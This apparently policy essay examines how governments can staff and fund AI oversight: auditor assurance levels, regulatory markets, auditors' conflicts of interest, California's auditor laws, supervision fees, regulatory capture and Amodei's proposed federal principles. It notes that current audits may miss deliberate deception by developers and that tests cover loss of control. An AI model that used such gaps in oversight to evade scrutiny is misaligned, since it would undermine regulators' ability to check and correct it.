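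Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the firm. For example, a company may control its best-known product well but not an internal model with wider permissions. It can also relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves. The researchers therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

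Their four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give. The last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can catch | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Some honest mistakes about one system | Already |
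| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, records of compute use, safety documents and staff | Some honest mistakes about the company's practices too | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, and freedom to pursue any concern | Subtler errors and some deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Any significant deception | Not yet |

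They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. So even by their supporters' standards, today's audits can find a developer's mistakes but will probably miss a deliberate lie. A regulator that suspects a developer of lying still needs staff who can understand the developer's records and the power to demand them.

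Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving most audits to private firms. Most governments struggle to recruit and keep the right experts and to adapt as models change, and it's safer not to give any single institution all the power over AI oversight. The AI Office's slow hiring supports the first reason, though AISI's growth suggests that a government can do much better if it relaxes its own procedures. CAISI's experience supports the second, because White House officials were able to stop it from publishing test results.

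The paper rejects a purely private system and proposes that governments set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. It suggests an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that inspects American accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would probably get more work under this plan.

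Private auditing doesn't reduce the number of experts needed. METR has six people inside Anthropic. Teams of the same size at all six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, about as many as the AI Office has to examine the most capable models, and they would come from the same small pool. Private firms can pay these people more and hire them faster, and several governments can use the same audit. But a government benefits from these advantages only if it can tell a good audit from a bad one.

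### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who worked on both proposals for a register of models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy supervision from one of them. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to achieve it cheaply and well. Unlike auditors, who check whether a company follows somebody else's rules, these regulators would write the rules themselves. The government would measure the results and take away the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

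Private regulation could work well where officials can count and compare outcomes, such as crashes per million miles for self-driving cars. Rare disasters make it much harder to judge a private regulator. By the rule used for black-box tests, if no disaster happens in n company-years, the yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If six companies each go five years without a disaster, that makes 30 company-years, and each company's rate could still be as high as about one disaster every ten years. A government can't wait that long to find out that a private regulator is ineffective. It would have to set other targets, such as results on tests for dangerous abilities, and would need staff who understand those tests.

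Competition also gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. The threat of losing their licence is meant to keep regulators from being too lenient, but it is only credible if other regulators are ready to take over their clients. With half a dozen leading developers to supervise, there may never be more than two or three regulators in the market.

### Conflicts of interest

Financial auditing has long shown what happens when a company pays its own examiner. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts in partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Brundage and colleagues use Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Andersen as a whole was not in that position, since Enron brought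 in less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it heavily, and they made the judgments that mattered. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the accounting oversight board and banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though those companies still pay for their audits.

The AI market could be worse in this respect because there are so few clients. Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value and an honest report would lose it one of them. It can keep the client by softening the report, but if the supervisor finds out, it loses its licence and all n clients. With a probability p of being caught, softening the report pays unless

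n × (1 − p) < n − 1, which means p > 1/n

A 1 per cent chance of getting caught would deter an accounting firm with 100 clients, but an AI auditor with two clients would need to face a chance of more than 50 per cent. This is a worst case, since most auditors also care about their reputation, many care about the truth, and mission-driven nonprofits do a good deal of AI evaluation. Still, it suggests that a public supervisor would have to recheck a large share of AI audits, so the supervisor can't be a small office that only issues licences.

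Auditors who take no fee still depend on the company for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they get invited back, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November 2026, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves their team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. Those employees may also be cautious about what they say. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's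 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

Evaluators have written their own independence rules in AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the group's members share funders and board members, and that some of their leaders used to work for AI companies. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no such rule can stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. Shared funders don't prove that anybody softened a finding, and METR has published conclusions awkward for Anthropic. But a regulator that relies on these organisations needs rules it can enforce itself.

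### California's rules for auditors

California passed the first such rules in the United States in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register from January 2029. Auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years. The 12-month rule closes part of the gap over recent jobs. A pending job offer might fall under a broader ban on interests that could impair an auditor's objectivity, but the state would first have to learn of the offer.

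SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate their expertise to the state. The state must publish the requirements by May 2027. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but a court may consider an audit if someone sues a developer over harm from its model. That incentive will probably attract careful companies more than careless ones.

In November an expert panel recommended going much further. Hadfield was one of its four members, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel's plan resembles a regulatory market, but with compulsory audits and the state setting more of the rules. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn state standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings. The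 panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. That would remove most of an auditor's reason to please a client, since it would no longer lose its next job over a harsh report. The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature would have to pass them.

The state would have a lot of work to do under this plan. Officials would have to write the standards, judge which auditors are competent, match them to companies and act on what they find. An unredacted 100-page report on a company's training methods is useful only if someone in the office can understand it.

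### One hub for many regulators

Britain considered sharing experts instead. In *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported on interviews with regulators and proposed a common hub to train their staff, pool research and tools, and bring regulators together on problems that cross their boundaries. The evidence that three regulators gave Parliament four years later supports the idea, because Ofcom could afford dozens of AI specialists and the equality regulator could not. Both need people who understand how language models work, but they don't need all of those people every week.

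The government did not set up the hub in that form. In its 2023 white paper it planned to put some central support inside government, and in February 2024 it promised £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools. Split equally among the 13 or more British regulators that deal with AI, that is less than £800,000 each, enough to employ perhaps eight specialists for a year. Four of the larger regulators, including Ofcom and the data protection regulator, opened an "AI and Digital Hub" in April 2024 as a one-year pilot. It answered companies' questions about how several regulators' rules applied to a new product. That is a useful service, but it does little for a regulator that is short of experts.

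A hub's engineers could tell the equality regulator how a hiring tool ranks applicants, but someone who knows discrimination law has to decide whether the ranking is unlawful. The smallest regulators would also have to compete for the hub's time with larger ones that know better what to ask for. Each of the smallest regulators therefore needs at least one or two people who can frame a technical question and understand the answer.

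### Charging companies for supervision

Money is the part of the problem that a legislature can fix most directly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission for supervising them. Each year the Commission estimates what the work will cost and divides the sum according to the number of users:

platform's fee = cost of supervision × platform's users ÷ users of all the platforms covered

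No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. The first round of fees came to about €45 million. A platform with a fifth of all the users would owe €9 million, or less if its profit was below €18 billion.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and the EU's General Court annulled them in September 2025. The judges objected to the type of legal act the Commission had used to set out its method for counting users, not to charging platforms. They gave the Commission up to a year to correct the problem.

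The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no such fee for providers of general-purpose models. California's panel has suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, but the money would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than supervisors. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive, which is a poor idea unless audits are compulsory.

A fee copied from the Digital Services Act would work badly for AI, because a laboratory that spent billions on new models while making a loss would pay nothing. It would be better to base the fee on compute spending. A charge of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 would raise almost $10 million, about as much as CAISI receives from Congress in a year.

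Fees already help explain why some regulators cope better than others. Ofcom gets much of its income from the industries it regulates, and large online services now pay for its work on online safety. The equality regulator is funded by a government grant and has no comparable group of companies to charge, since its rules apply to almost every employer. But fees can't fix the slow recruitment and rigid pay scale that held back the AI Office even when it had posts to fill. A regulator that depends on fees may also hesitate to drive away the companies that pay them, so the law has to set the amount in a way that companies can't negotiate.

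### AI tools for supervisors

AI could help a small staff most with reading. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 incident reports a year and an official can read 20 a day. Reading them all would take 500 working days. If software picks out 500 reports as serious, the official can read those plus a random 300 of the rest in 40 days. If none of the 300 is serious, the software has probably missed fewer than 1 per cent of the 9,500 it set aside, but that could still mean up to 95 serious incidents that nobody has read about. The authority has to decide whether the time saved justifies that many misses, and repeat the check whenever the software changes.

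Measured gains are much smaller than in this example. In a British government trial in late 2024, more than 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and, by their own estimates, saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a working day. The same saving across the roughly 72 people who enforce the AI Act would be equivalent to about four extra employees. However, a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the figure is probably too low for what a supervisor could do today, although none of the civil servants in the trial was trying to work out why a model had misbehaved.

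In the summer of 2026, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones. The investigators were among the best in the field, and an official with less experience would find such mistakes harder to notice.

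American agencies have still adopted AI widely. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo writes that they reported 3,611 uses in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The inventory doesn't measure how much work these uses save. Caputo sees great promise in the tools because agencies have so much to read. For example, a recent change to one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

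Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and reopen the legal process when an update amounts to a change in the rules. Judges would defer to an agency that had audited its tools properly. This seems right, since a company that loses a case because of a regulator's software will want to know whether the software works. But the agency would then have to audit its own AI as well as the AI it regulates. If the tool runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the agency also depends on a company it may have to investigate.

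### How regulators become dependent

Economists and political scientists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Bribery is the crudest cause and probably not the most common. A regulator that can't do its job without the industry's people and information can be captured even when everyone acts in good faith.

Both kinds of dependence contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's designs on its behalf. These employees knew the aircraft better than the FAA's staff did, but Boeing paid their salaries. A congressional investigation later found that 39 per cent of the employees in this role who answered a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also relied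 on Boeing for information about the new flight-control software involved in both crashes, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. Brundage and colleagues see the case as a warning against letting companies certify themselves.

AI regulators borrow people too. The "tours of duty" that Kratsios proposed for CAISI carry a similar risk, because a tester who expects to return to a laboratory next year has some reason to be lenient with it. But a ban on people from industry would exclude many of the people who know how the models work. AISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models even though it had recruited from that company, so hiring from industry doesn't have to make a regulator lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, in either direction. The same rule would make sense for regulators,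 though they would lose some recruits.

Dependence on company information is harder to avoid. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Without those checks, regulators would have to take the developers' word. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 but follows a separate one in practice. He doubts that a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A regulator can protect itself by repeating a sample of the company's tests and by also getting information from employees and customers. It needs a few strong engineers on its own staff to do this, even if outsiders do most of the routine work.

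### Amodei's principles for a federal law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would combine government testing with licensed auditors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it in-house, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
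- Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, whom the government could employ or license.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
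- An agency would block models whose abilities pass certain limits until the safeguards catch up.

The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days at first, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so the wait would give outside examiners about enough time for one such assessment. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait, which is too short for that. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

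Amodei says nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company is enough to endanger the public. Under the plan, states could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from being sued. On liability, the plan is tougher than California's SB 813, under which an audit may help a company in court.

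Critics object that Anthropic would in effect be choosing its own examiners. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative opinion site, argues that the organisations able to do this work belong to the same movement as Anthropic and share its funders. It overstates the case by treating them as if Anthropic controlled them. But few other organisations could win a licence at first, and Bak-Coleman's more careful account of the evaluators' ties points to the same problem. The objection would be much weaker if the government supplied or assigned the evaluators, as California's panel suggests.

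Hot Air also argues that the law would slow American companies while Chinese ones, whose best models are close behind, carried on. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation. It is uncertain how much time this would gain. Hot Air also repeats the complaint that a 10^25 FLOP cutoff would cover small firms. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June covers only developers above that cutoff that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A bill that kept those conditions would exempt almost every startup.

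Mowshowitz supports the principles but worries that the tests and audits would not be backed by enforcement. The leading laboratories already test their models and give some outsiders access, so a law adds little unless somebody can stop a release when the results are bad. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto it, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

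If the law did pass, the agency would need far more staff and a far larger budget than it has. Amodei suggests that CAISI, under its new name, set limits on abilities and block models that exceed them. It would also have to license auditors, check their work and defend its decisions against some of the richest companies in the world. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's June plan, which relied on outside assessors and agreed methods of measurement. Most of these did not exist yet, and the plan left much of the work of creating them to governments.
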